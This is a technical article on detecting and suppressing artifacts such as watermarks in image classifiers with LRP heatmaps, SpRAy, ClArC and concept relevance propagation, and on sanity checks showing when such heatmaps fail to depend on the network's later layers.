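They first tested the score on handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they coloured a fifth of that digit's pictures and trained a network. The score was high for six of the ten networks. In five of those six, accuracy fell below 30 per cent when every validation digit had the colour, compared with 98 to 99 per cent on uncoloured digits. At least one problem went undetected, because the score was close to zero for the digit 8 network even though that network often mistook coloured digits for an 8.

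On ImageNet, with a VGG-16 network, the ranking led to these suspected artifacts:

| Class | Recurring feature |
|---|---|
| Laptop | The same computer-drawn lid, with different pictures on it |
| Garbage truck | A watermark in the bottom left corner |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre, and a second watermark at the bottom right |
| Mountain bike | A grey border with a watermark |
| Stole | Mannequin heads; rounded picture corners |
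| Jigsaw puzzle | An identical pattern of puzzle pieces |
| Swimming trunks | Bare male upper bodies |

Some of these, such as the border and the watermarks, are artifacts in the strict sense. Mannequin heads and bare chests are closer to context, since shops display stoles on mannequins and people wear swimming trunks without a shirt.

To check the ranking, the team inspected the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 chosen at random. A high score was a good indicator of a suspected artifact, but a few of the lowest-scoring classes also contained one. The inspectors decided what counted as an artifact, so the check measures how well the ranking agrees with their judgement.

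Anders and colleagues tested a simpler method that uses no heatmaps and instead looks for outliers among a network's activations. When they put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, the method found the patched pictures no better than chance. It found them perfectly when they put the patch on pictures of other things and changed the labels to "airplane". The patch is then the only evidence for the label, whereas an ordinary artifact appears alongside a real aeroplane and is harder to isolate.

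### Suppressing an artifact

Once SpRAy has identified a group of affected pictures, developers can use them to make the model less sensitive to the artifact. Anders and colleagues developed two methods for doing this, which they call class artifact compensation (ClArC). Both methods need a description of the artifact, which can simply be its pixels if it is a watermark in a fixed position. Mannequin heads vary from picture to picture, so the team described them as a direction in the network's activations.

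To find the direction, they recorded one layer's activations for images of one class, some with the artifact and some without. They then trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Its weights, scaled to length 1, form a vector *v* that points from the activations without the artifact towards those with it.

The projective method, P-ClArC, adds a step after that layer. It replaces the activations *a* with

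$$a' = a + (v \cdot z - v \cdot a)\,v$$

where *z* is the average activation of the pictures without the artifact. Suppose that *v* = (0.6, 0.8), that *v·z* = 2 and that a picture has activations (5, 5). Its position along *v* is 7, so the method moves it back by 5 units, to (2, 1). Every picture ends up at position 2 along *v*, and later layers can no longer use differences in that direction. This requires no retraining of the network.

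The augmentative method, A-ClArC, adds the artifact to some pictures of every class and continues the training, so the artifact stops being informative about the class. On the coloured digits, some networks were only 10 per cent accurate when every test digit had the colour. After A-ClArC, all of them came close to their usual 99 per cent. Results on ImageNet were more mixed. With the puzzle pattern on every validation picture, A-ClArC brought accuracy back to about 50 per cent, while ordinary further training left it far lower. A-ClArC made little difference for the garbage-truck watermark, partly because adding that watermark had hardly affected the network.

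Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC on ImageNet and two smaller datasets, ISIC 2019 and Adience. ISIC 2019 contains photographs of skin lesions, and colourful plasters appear only next to benign moles (melanocytic nevi). Adience contains faces, and a network trained to classify them as male or female used shirt collars as evidence for "male". The team shifted each network's activations for every picture along the artifact's direction, then applied P-ClArC. The table gives average class scores, rescaled for ImageNet and taken after softmax for the other two.

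| Artifact | Class score | Original | Direction added | Then suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mannequin heads (ImageNet) | True class | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| | Stole | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Plasters (ISIC 2019) | True class | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| | Benign mole | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Shirt collars (Adience) | Female | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| | Male | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

P-ClArC would recover much of the score even if *v* described the wrong feature, because it removes the same direction that the test adds. Anders and colleagues acknowledge this and use LRP to check what *v* describes. In a late layer of the skin network, the heatmaps for *v* marked the plasters, and after suppression the network's relevance moved from the plasters to the moles. This is encouraging, but this check also relies on heatmaps. Pasting plasters beside malignant lesions would be a more direct test.

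Ordinary accuracy changed little on ImageNet, where average scores on unaltered pictures changed by at most 0.03. On Adience, accuracy fell below its original 94.02 per cent. Suppression in the late layer corrected 8.4 per cent of the errors on men and 3.1 per cent of those on women, but it also turned 0.4 per cent of the correct answers for men and 0.9 per cent of those for women into errors. If the error rate was 6 per cent for both, that is about 5 corrections and 4 new errors per 1,000 men, and 2 corrections and 8 new errors per 1,000 women.

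A fall in accuracy is hard to interpret. The test pictures contain the same association between collars and men, so a network that stops using collars should lose some correct answers. Damage to legitimate features would also lower accuracy. There are signs of both on Adience. The direction came only from pictures of men, and it partly captured uncovered ears as well as collars. In pictures of women, suppression did not reliably remove collars, and in one case it removed a pearl necklace.

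### What does the model recognise there?

An ordinary heatmap shows where the relevance is, but several features can occupy the same place. Red on a bird's head could come from the colour or shape of a stripe, or from the eye beside it. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) separate these contributions by channel. A channel is one filter's responses at all positions in the picture.

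Concept relevance propagation (CRP) begins like LRP, but at a chosen layer it keeps the relevance of one or more selected channels, sets the rest to zero and continues down to the pixels. In the earlier two-input network, the full heatmap under the basic rule gave the artifact a relevance of 5 and the object 0. Keeping only $h_1$ gives the artifact 1 and the object 2, and keeping only $h_2$ gives 4 and −2. The two partial heatmaps add up to the full one, and they show that the object's 0 was the sum of evidence for the class (2) and against it (−2).

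The user finds out what a channel responds to by looking at the pictures in which it had the most relevance. Achtibat and colleagues prefer these to the pictures that activate it most, because a channel can be very active without contributing to the class score. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap emphasised the head. CRP identified channels for a red spot, black eyes and a dotted texture, and the dotted texture on the body contributed most to the prediction.

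Researchers used the method to investigate a watermark on an ImageNet picture of a safe. The heatmap highlighted a horizontal band where the watermark was, and the most relevant filters there responded to thin white strokes in written characters. The researchers switched off the 20 most relevant filters one after another and recorded the network's confidence. They concluded that the filters contributed to the prediction but were not decisive, so the network must also have used other features of the safe.

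This intervenes on the model, so it is better evidence of reliance than the heatmap. It does not isolate the watermark completely, because the same filters can respond to other thin strokes. One of them, filter 361, also had high relevance for whistles, mops, screws and can openers, where similar watermarks appeared. But it also responded to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. Deleting it to remove the watermark problem could therefore make the network worse at recognising pumas.

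Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether the extra information helps people. They trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border, and asked participants to judge from an explanation whether the border had affected a prediction. With CRP, participants judged correctly in 89 per cent of the cases where it had and 73 per cent of those where it had not. With Grad-CAM, an attribution method that produces coarser heatmaps, the figures were 75 and 53 per cent. With integrated gradients, another attribution method, participants did little better than guessing (54 and 50 per cent) but were the most confident, at about 77 per cent. The participants knew which artifact to look for, so the study doesn't show how well CRP would help them discover an unknown one.

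### Moving artifacts, small groups and human judgement

The original SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it works best when an artifact appears in the same place across images. If two heatmaps have all their relevance in different cells, the distance between the heatmaps is the same whether those cells are neighbours or at opposite corners. A watermark whose position varies across images may therefore never form a cluster.

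One remedy is to align the heatmaps before clustering them. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans and first warps the heatmaps to a standard brain, so that each cell refers to the same anatomy in every patient. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) uses SpRAy to investigate shortcuts that arise when software removes the skull from a scan. As with the aeroplane padding, the suspected source is how the images were prepared.

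Another remedy is to cluster the relevance of a deeper layer, where a channel may respond to the same feature wherever it appears in the picture. Anders and colleagues found that the laptop lids separated best at the input and the heatmaps for swimming trunks in an intermediate layer. Delzer and Bender add that deeper layers can help distinguish features that overlap in the picture, such as a colour cast and a background texture. But people can't read the relevance of a deep layer as a heatmap, so they have to work out what the example pictures in a cluster have in common.

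Rare artifacts remain difficult to find. Each heatmap is linked to at least *k* others, so a completely separate group needs at least *k* + 1 members. With 400 pictures and *k* = 6, six pictures that share an artifact cannot form such a group. Delzer and Bender encountered the problem of small groups in 2026, when they used SpRAy to label which pictures contained a misleading feature. They chose small datasets in which few pictures broke the association between that feature and the class, and found that SpRAy performed poorly with the severe imbalance and with complex features.

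Even a well-separated cluster may not be an artifact. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct of 32 clusters contained good examples of the class, and the cluster of bare upper bodies came third. Whether the puzzle pattern is an artifact is debatable. Anders and colleagues treat it as one because the same cut lines recur in many pictures, but they note that in many of those pictures the pattern is the only thing that identifies the object as a jigsaw puzzle. SpRAy can group such pictures, but a person still has to decide whether the model should use what they share.

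## Does the heatmap depend on what the network has learned?

Heatmaps, alone or in clusters, are informative about a network only if they depend on what it has learned. A method that only marked sharp edges, for example, would highlight a copyright tag in any network. Researchers test for this by damaging the network and checking whether the heatmap changes. The results for LRP depend on the propagation rule. If every layer uses the positive-only rule, the heatmap depends on the early layers but hardly at all on the later ones, where the network separates the classes.

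### Replacing trained weights with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmap after each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

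They tested seven methods:

- The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed.
- SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, changed substantially when they shuffled the labels.
- Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies its result by that of Grad-CAM.
- Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. The signed values lost almost all correlation with the original heatmap as soon as the top layers were random, but the absolute values stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several more steps.

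Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP, but their mixed result for gradient times input also applies to LRP with the basic rule in every layer, because the two methods are the same in a ReLU network without biases. The heatmap's pattern of red and blue changes when random weights replace the trained ones in the upper layers. But if the heatmap shows absolute values, it can still look convincing when the network is partly random.

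### LRP rules that ignore the later layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested LRP directly, along with several related methods. They used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, with 200 images for each result. They also found a bug in the earlier code that had kept Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps identical when the early layers were randomised. With the bug fixed, the heatmaps still did not depend on the last layer.

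Besides randomising the weights from the last layer backwards, they ran two tests that left the trained network intact. One compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class. The other replaced the relevance at a later layer with one set of random numbers, then another, and measured how similar the two results were by the time they reached the early layers.

Structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, was used to compare heatmaps. For one group of methods, including LRP with the positive-only rule, the heatmaps for the correct class and a random class had an SSIM very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Randomising the network's weights divided the methods into the same two groups.

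The test with random relevance used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly every method that modifies the backward pass, including the alpha-beta rule at its common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, the similarity was lower on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the heatmaps were noisier. In the six-layer network, the median similarity for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999.

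LRP with the basic rule did not show this effect, and neither did DeepLIFT, which propagates the difference between a picture and a reference picture. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that DeepLIFT responded to random weights, as did all the tested methods that leave the gradient calculation unmodified.

### Why the heatmaps become the same

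The cause is the way the positive-only rule passes relevance through many layers. For a given picture, each backward step multiplies a list of relevances by a matrix:

$$R^{(l)} = M_l\,R^{(l+1)}, \qquad (M_l)_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}$$

Column *j* of $M_l$ lists the share of neuron *j*'s relevance that goes to each neuron in the layer below. The shares are nonnegative and add up to 1. With *n* layers, the backward pass is the product $C = M_1 M_2 \cdots M_n$. The heatmap for class *k* is column *k* of *C*, multiplied by the class score.

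Every column of a product *AB* is a mixture of the columns of *A*, in amounts given by *B*. If *B* has no negative entries, the mixture cannot point outside the range that the columns of *A* already span. Each further layer mixes the columns again and narrows the range, until all the columns point in nearly the same direction. The product then has approximately rank one, meaning that it is close to $c\gamma^\top$ for two fixed lists of numbers *c* and γ. For any starting relevance *v*,

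$$Cv \approx c\,(\gamma^\top v)$$

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the choice of class can change the heatmap's strength or sign but not its pattern.

For example, suppose every layer uses the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Dividing it by 3 makes each column add up to 1, so each neuron passes two thirds of its relevance to one neuron below and one third to the other. The relevance for "horse" starts at the first neuron and the relevance for "car" at the second, and the two inputs are the tag and the rest of the picture.

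| Layers | Rows of the product, before dividing | Cosine similarity of the columns | Tag's share for "horse" | Tag's share for "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 0.8 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 2 | (5, 4), (4, 5) | 0.976 | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| 4 | (41, 40), (40, 41) | 0.9997 | 50.6% | 49.4% |

The difference between the two classes shrinks to a third of its previous size with every layer. After four layers, the heatmaps are practically the same, although the top layer sent most of the relevance for each class to a different neuron.

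Sixt and colleagues prove the general result for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, provided that no column of the limit is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Real networks have a finite number of layers, but in simulations with layer sizes like those of VGG-16, the columns became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications. Convolutional layers converge more slowly than fully connected ones because each neuron exchanges relevance with only a small patch.

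Negative entries remove the guarantee of convergence. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) has columns at right angles, and so do all its powers. But a few negative entries do not always prevent convergence, as the results for α = 2 and β = 1 show. DeepLIFT also supports this explanation. It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other on the way down through the network, and when Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

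### Did "horse" in particular draw on the tag?

Suppose a positive-only heatmap for "horse" is red on the copyright tag. If the backward pass has converged, the heatmaps for "car" and every other class have the same pattern. The red shows that the tag strongly activates the network's early filters and that some of this activity passes upwards, but not that the tag raised the horse score more than the car score, or even raised the horse score at all.

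The colours can also suggest a false contrast between classes. If the class score is negative, the positive-only rule turns the whole heatmap blue. A tag that is red for "horse" and blue for "car" may therefore reflect only the signs of the two scores.

Such a heatmap still depends partly on the network. The matrices contain the picture's activations and the trained weights of the early layers, so the heatmap differs between pictures and between networks with different early filters. Sixt and colleagues accept that this may be enough for some purposes. In brain scans, local low-level features can be sufficient to identify Alzheimer's disease, and the scan contains no competing object. They suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because the standard datasets usually show one class of object per picture and because people can easily blame the network for a strange heatmap.

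The objection barely weakens the finding about the copyright tag, because the Fisher vector model is not a deep stack of layers and the evidence includes edits to the tag. It weakens the evidence from the aeroplane heatmaps more, because they came from applying the alpha-beta rule to a deep network. It doesn't weaken the padding tests, which measured the aeroplane score directly.

### Problems with randomising from the top

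In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, defend it against the way others had used the randomisation test. They agree that random weights should change a heatmap, but argue that the amount of change is a poor measure of the heatmap's quality.

Their first argument concerns noise. SSIM compares two heatmaps *A* and *B* patch by patch, and one of its factors is

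$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so this factor is close to zero as well. A method that produced random dots would therefore get an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage in this test.

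The second argument is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's processing intact. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of lake, nothing above them can respond to it either, so a good heatmap should leave that patch blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a randomised neuron receives input from two equally large groups of neurons, one with activations ten times as strong as the other. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution exceeds it only about 3 per cent of the time.

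Skip connections preserve even more when a layer is randomised. After Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores were still clearly correlated with the original scores. The LRP heatmap hardly changed because most of the relevance travelled through the skip connection. Since the network's output had changed only partly, a completely different heatmap would have misrepresented the network.

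Binder and colleagues also compared the methods in a test that changes the picture instead of the network. They replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each picture, one after another, with blurred copies and recorded the drop in the softmax score. Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks, several LRP variants and Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This is good evidence that these methods find regions that matter to the network. It is weaker evidence of class sensitivity, because a method that marks the most strongly activated features regardless of class could also do well on a picture of a single object.

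These arguments weaken any ranking of methods by SSIM, but they do not explain all of Sixt and colleagues' evidence. Noise can lower similarity scores, so it does not explain why some are close to 1. In the comparison between the correct class and a random class, the whole network is still trained, so leftover activations from a damaged network cannot explain the similarity. The two classes may well use many of the same features, but if a tag raises one class's score and lowers the other's, their heatmaps should differ at the tag.

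### Revised randomisation tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test with a smooth version that averages each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing, so that a method gains less from producing noise. The gradient-based methods then did worse, while the positive-only rule barely changed. On VGG-16, the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise explained only a small part of it.

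Their efficient version does not compare heatmaps pixel by pixel. It sorts the relevance values of each heatmap into 100 bins and calculates the entropy ξ, which is high when the values are spread evenly over the bins. The result is the relative increase after randomising the whole network:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\text{random network}) - \xi(\text{trained network})}{\xi(\text{trained network})}$$

A positive result means the heatmap has become less orderly, as expected when the network no longer has anything meaningful to explain. Every method's heatmaps changed to some degree under randomisation, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods pass a yes-or-no test of sensitivity to the weights. No method was consistently best, and in some settings LRP with the epsilon rule ranked slightly below random attributions.

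The order of randomisation also mattered. With the positive-only rule, heatmaps looked almost unaffected when randomisation started at the output, but changed more when it started at the input. Hedström and colleagues regard starting at the input as the fairer test because it disrupts activations that starting at the output leaves in place. However, it damages the early layers first, and nobody disputes that positive-only heatmaps depend on those. The rank-one argument is about the later layers, which only starting at the output isolates. In both orders, the network's accuracy fell to chance after the first step. A heatmap that hardly changes when the last layer is randomised cannot show how that layer turned features into a correct answer.

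The outcome can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to recognise one or the other. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one by highlighting the object each network was trained to recognise. But the two networks could differ in every layer, so this does not show that the method responds to the later layers in particular.

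### Restoring class sensitivity

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) found that LRP heatmaps did not discriminate between classes and proposed Contrastive LRP as a remedy. The method computes one heatmap for the chosen class and another for all the other classes, scales each so that its values add up to 1, subtracts the second from the first and keeps only the positive values.

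In the four-layer example, subtracting the "car" shares from the "horse" shares leaves about 0.012 for the tag and −0.012 for the rest of the picture. The sign correctly shows which class favours the tag, but almost all of the relevance has cancelled. Much less may remain in a deep network. For one picture, Sixt and colleagues scaled VGG-16's positive-only heatmaps for "King Charles spaniel" and "Persian cat" to between 0 and 1, then subtracted the first from the second. The absolute differences added up to only 0.000371. Rescaling makes the remainder visible but doesn't restore detail lost in the backward pass. Subtracting the classes at the output and propagating the difference gives the same result, because each backward step multiplies by a fixed matrix.

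Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommend the other remedy, a composite of rules. Sixt and colleagues agree that its heatmaps change with the class on VGG-16, but they found that convergence begins again in the convolutional layers, where the composite uses the alpha-beta rule. Choosing a different class can make a whole area of the heatmap stronger or weaker, but it cannot bring out different details within that area.

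This may be enough to locate a tag. VGG-16's fully connected layers receive a 7×7 grid, whose cells are spaced 32 pixels apart in an image 224 pixels wide. A composite heatmap could therefore show that the "horse" score relied more on the corner with the tag than the "car" score did, but it would be poor evidence that the "horse" score relied on the lettering rather than the grass behind it.

The composite helps less on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. The network's last convolutional layers work on a 7×7 grid, where a few 3×3 filters can mix relevance across the whole picture. Sixt and colleagues found that the composite did not prevent convergence on ResNet-50.

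### Which LRP heatmaps does the objection still reach?

| Rules | Behaviour in these tests | Evidence about one class in particular |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, or epsilon with a tiny ε, throughout | Does not converge | Yes, but noisy in deep networks |
| Positive-only throughout | Converges fastest | Almost none |
| α = 2, β = 1 throughout | Converges | Very little |
| α = 5, β = 4 throughout | Converges less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 | Some, but noisy |
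| Composite on VGG-16 | Converges only in the convolutional layers | Coarse location |
| Composite on ResNet-50 | Converges | Little |

Sixt and colleagues did not test the gamma rule, and their theorem does not cover it because the rule keeps some negative contributions. The rule probably converges too when γ is large. In one VGG-16 experiment, Binder and colleagues reduced γ from 1 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers and used the basic rule in the fully connected layers. This seems a reasonable compromise, but their experiment did not compare classes.

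The problem can also return in new variants of LRP. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP, which applies LRP after splitting the network into parts. In the randomisation test, SplitLRP's heatmaps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The paper explains that changing the final layer's weights hardly affects the relevance it passes down. It acknowledges Binder and colleagues' criticism of the test, but a correlation this high is hard to attribute to the test alone.

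Other studies now randomise every layer before comparing heatmaps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) does this on 565 pictures, and warns that the heatmaps can remain misleadingly similar because some of their structure comes from the picture. A randomised network may also leave little to explain. The output of the randomised ResNet-50 no longer changed when two of the methods hid parts of the picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats passing a randomisation test as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative for the task.

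Class sensitivity also depends on the network. *CASE* (2025), which focuses on methods that use a layer's activations, retrained a DenseNet-201 five times. After each retraining, every method it tested gave distinct heatmaps for different classes. The paper attributes this to the architecture, in which a small set of channels responds to each class. A result for VGG-16 may therefore not hold for another architecture, even with the same propagation rules.

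Comparing the "horse" heatmap with those for a rival class and a few random classes also tests for convergence. If the tag's share of the absolute relevance is about 30 per cent for every class, the backward pass may have converged. If it is 30 per cent for "horse" and 5 per cent for the others, the later layers have affected the result, and the heatmap supports the prediction that removing the tag should lower the horse score more than the car score.

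## Does a highlighted artifact mean the model relies on it?

A model does not necessarily rely on a highlighted artifact. Even when a heatmap depends on the network's weights, it can show a watermark in red for reasons that have little to do with a learned shortcut. The watermark may simply be bright, or the network may use its pixels only to subtract the watermark from the object underneath. To test how much this matters, Clark and colleagues compared networks for which a watermark was a useful clue with networks for which it was not. LRP highlighted the watermark in all of them, most strongly in networks that had never seen one in training.

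### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues started with 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, scaled to 128×128 pixels. Their watermark was a light, translucent logo with a line of text at the top centre. It covered 1,983 pixels, about 12 per cent of the picture. They made the 80/20 dataset (watermarks on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats), the 50/50 dataset and a third without watermarks. They randomly split each dataset into training, validation and test sets five times, and trained five small convolutional networks on each split.

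The table gives the average area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Trained on | Tested on 80/20 | Tested on 50/50 | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| 50/50 | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The 80/20 networks clearly relied on the watermark, whereas the 50/50 networks did about equally well on all three test sets.

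Next, the team took test pictures without watermarks, made a watermarked copy of each, and explained every network's output for both versions. They used LRP with the epsilon rule, LRP with the alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1), and three other attribution methods. Two of these, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP, average gradients between the picture and a reference picture. The third, Deconvolution, passes only positive signals back through each ReLU.

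To measure the result, they defined the relative importance on the watermark (RIW), which is the mean absolute relevance of the watermark's pixels divided by the mean over the whole picture:

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{watermark}} |R_p|}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} |R_p|}$$

Here $N_w$ is the number of pixels in the watermark, $N$ is the number in the picture, and $|R_p|$ is the average absolute relevance of a pixel's three colour values. An RIW of 1 means that the watermark's pixels are no more relevant than average. At an RIW of 2, the watermark covers 12 per cent of the pixels and holds about 24 per cent of the absolute relevance.

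Clark and colleagues considered several reasons why a watermark might have a high RIW, each of which would produce a different pattern. If relevance depends on how informative the watermark is, the 80/20 networks should have the highest values. If networks use the watermark as a suppressor, the 50/50 networks should have much higher values than those trained without watermarks. If relevance depends mostly on novelty, only the networks trained without watermarks should have high values. If it depends on salience, meaning conspicuous brightness or sharp edges, all three groups should have high values on marked pictures and low values on unmarked ones.

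### About twice the average relevance

The results mostly fit the salience explanation. On unmarked pictures, the average RIW was between 1.0 and 1.2 for every method and every group of networks. The table gives the averages for marked pictures. Its last row comes from an edge filter that compares each pixel with its four neighbours and does not use the networks.

| Method | 80/20 networks | 50/50 networks | Trained without watermarks |
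|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Across all three groups, the presence of a watermark explained between 45 per cent (Deconvolution) and 67 per cent (LRP with the epsilon rule) of the variation in RIW. Whether a network had trained on the 80/20 or the 50/50 pictures explained at most 3 per cent. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied from picture to picture.

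The watermark's novelty seems to matter too, because the networks trained without watermarks had the highest RIW under every method. These were the only networks that could not have learned a watermark shortcut, but someone using the alpha-beta heatmaps to find networks with that shortcut would have picked them.

The figure of 3 per cent makes the 80/20 and 50/50 networks look more alike than they are, because it pools marked and unmarked pictures, and the large gap between the two increases the total variation. The published means and standard errors imply that among marked pictures alone, the choice between 80/20 and 50/50 training explains roughly 15 per cent of the variation for the epsilon rule and 19 per cent for the alpha-beta rule. If the values follow a bell curve, a random marked picture from the 80/20 group has a higher RIW than one from the 50/50 group about three times in four,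 which is better than guessing. But a developer with a single network has no 50/50 network to compare it with, and an RIW of 1.9 means little on its own when 1.7 is normal for a network without the shortcut.

Looking at more heatmaps would not solve this problem. Clark and colleagues extracted the main pattern of variation from the heatmaps of 1,440 watermarked pictures, and the watermark was clearly visible in that pattern for all three groups. SpRAy, which looks for recurring patterns in heatmaps, could therefore probably find a cluster of watermarked pictures even if the network had never learned to use the watermark.

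### Brightness and the coding of pixels

The values are high partly because several LRP rules multiply a pixel's value by a weight. If software codes black as 0 and white as 1, the basic rule gives a pixel of 0.9 nine times the relevance of a pixel of 0.1 with the same gradient. A light watermark therefore gets more relevance than a darker area with the same gradient, even before the network has learned anything about the watermark.

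Clark and colleagues tested this by reversing the code, so that 0 stood for the lightest colour and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and newly trained networks performed about as well as before. Adding the watermark now lowered the RIW in all three groups under the epsilon rule, but still raised it under the alpha-beta rule. Whether the watermark appeared to make that part of the picture more or less relevant therefore depended on the LRP rule. Brightness is not the only cause, since the alpha-beta rule highlighted the watermark under both codes. The watermark's sharp edges, which are the same in either code, may be another.

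In a second experiment, the team trained networks to separate animals from vehicles in 30,000 photographs, using each pixel's hue, lightness and saturation as inputs. In one dataset, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In another, they darkened a quarter and brightened a quarter of each class. Networks trained on the first dataset scored 0.968 on similar pictures but only 0.643 on the second kind, so they relied heavily on lightness. But the lightness values received more of the relevance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones whichever dataset the networks were trained on, under both LRP rules. The gap was wider for the networks that relied on lightness, particularly with the alpha-beta rule, so training had some effect.

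Retrained networks can differ in other ways, so these experiments do not completely isolate the code. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, avoided this by constructing two networks that give identical outputs. The first recognised handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel value and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate:

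$$x' = x + m, \qquad b' = b - w^\top m$$

with *m* = −1 for every pixel. The sums in the first layer are then the same as before, and so is everything above them. The gradients did not change either, but the heatmaps from LRP and from gradient times input did.

Suppose a network adds the values of two pixels, one on a white tag (1) and one on a grey horse (0.5), to get a score of 1.5. The basic rule gives the tag a relevance of 1 and the horse 0.5. Now suppose a second network receives the same pixels with 1 subtracted from each, so the values are 0 and −0.5, and adds a bias of 2 to bring the score back to 1.5. The rule gives the tag a relevance of 0 in this network, even though painting the white pixel black lowers the score by 1 in both.

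The shift can vary from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues added a fixed checked pattern to every digit and again adjusted the biases to compensate. The network's output did not change, but the checks appeared in the LRP heatmap.

This objection does not apply to every propagation rule. The box rule measures each pixel against the lowest and highest values it could have, and these limits shift with the code. In the example, it gives the tag 1 and the horse 0.5 both before and after the shift. Reversing the code does not change these values either, if the first layer's weights and biases are adjusted to match. The flat and w-squared rules ignore pixel values. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the w-squared rule in the first layer when they explained networks that play video games, because the black background had a value of zero and would otherwise have received no relevance. A composite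 with one of these rules in the first layer, which Clark and colleagues did not test, should therefore be less biased towards bright watermarks, though it could still favour sharp edges.

### Pixels that cancel the watermark

A watermark can also attract relevance because the network uses part of it as a suppressor, to cancel noise in other pixels. Suppose a watermark covers the animal at one pixel and plain background at another. The first pixel records the signal from the animal plus the brightness of the watermark, $x_1 = 1 + 3 = 4$. The second records only the watermark, $x_2 = 3$. A model that computes $x_1 - x_2 = 1$ recovers the signal exactly.

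The basic rule gives $x_1$ a relevance of 4 and $x_2$ a relevance of −3. In absolute values, the second pixel has 43 per cent of the total, although it contains no information about the animal. With α = 2 and β = 1, the relevances are 2 and −1, so the second pixel's share is a third, and with the positive-only rule its share is zero.

LRP is working correctly here, because the model does use the second pixel. If $x_2$ alone drops to 0, the output rises from 1 to 4. But removing the watermark from the whole picture lowers both pixels by 3 and leaves the output at 1, so the model relies on the second pixel but not on the watermark. Covering a highlighted region with grey can therefore give a different result from removing the artifact cleanly, and only the second test shows whether the model would fail on pictures without the artifact.

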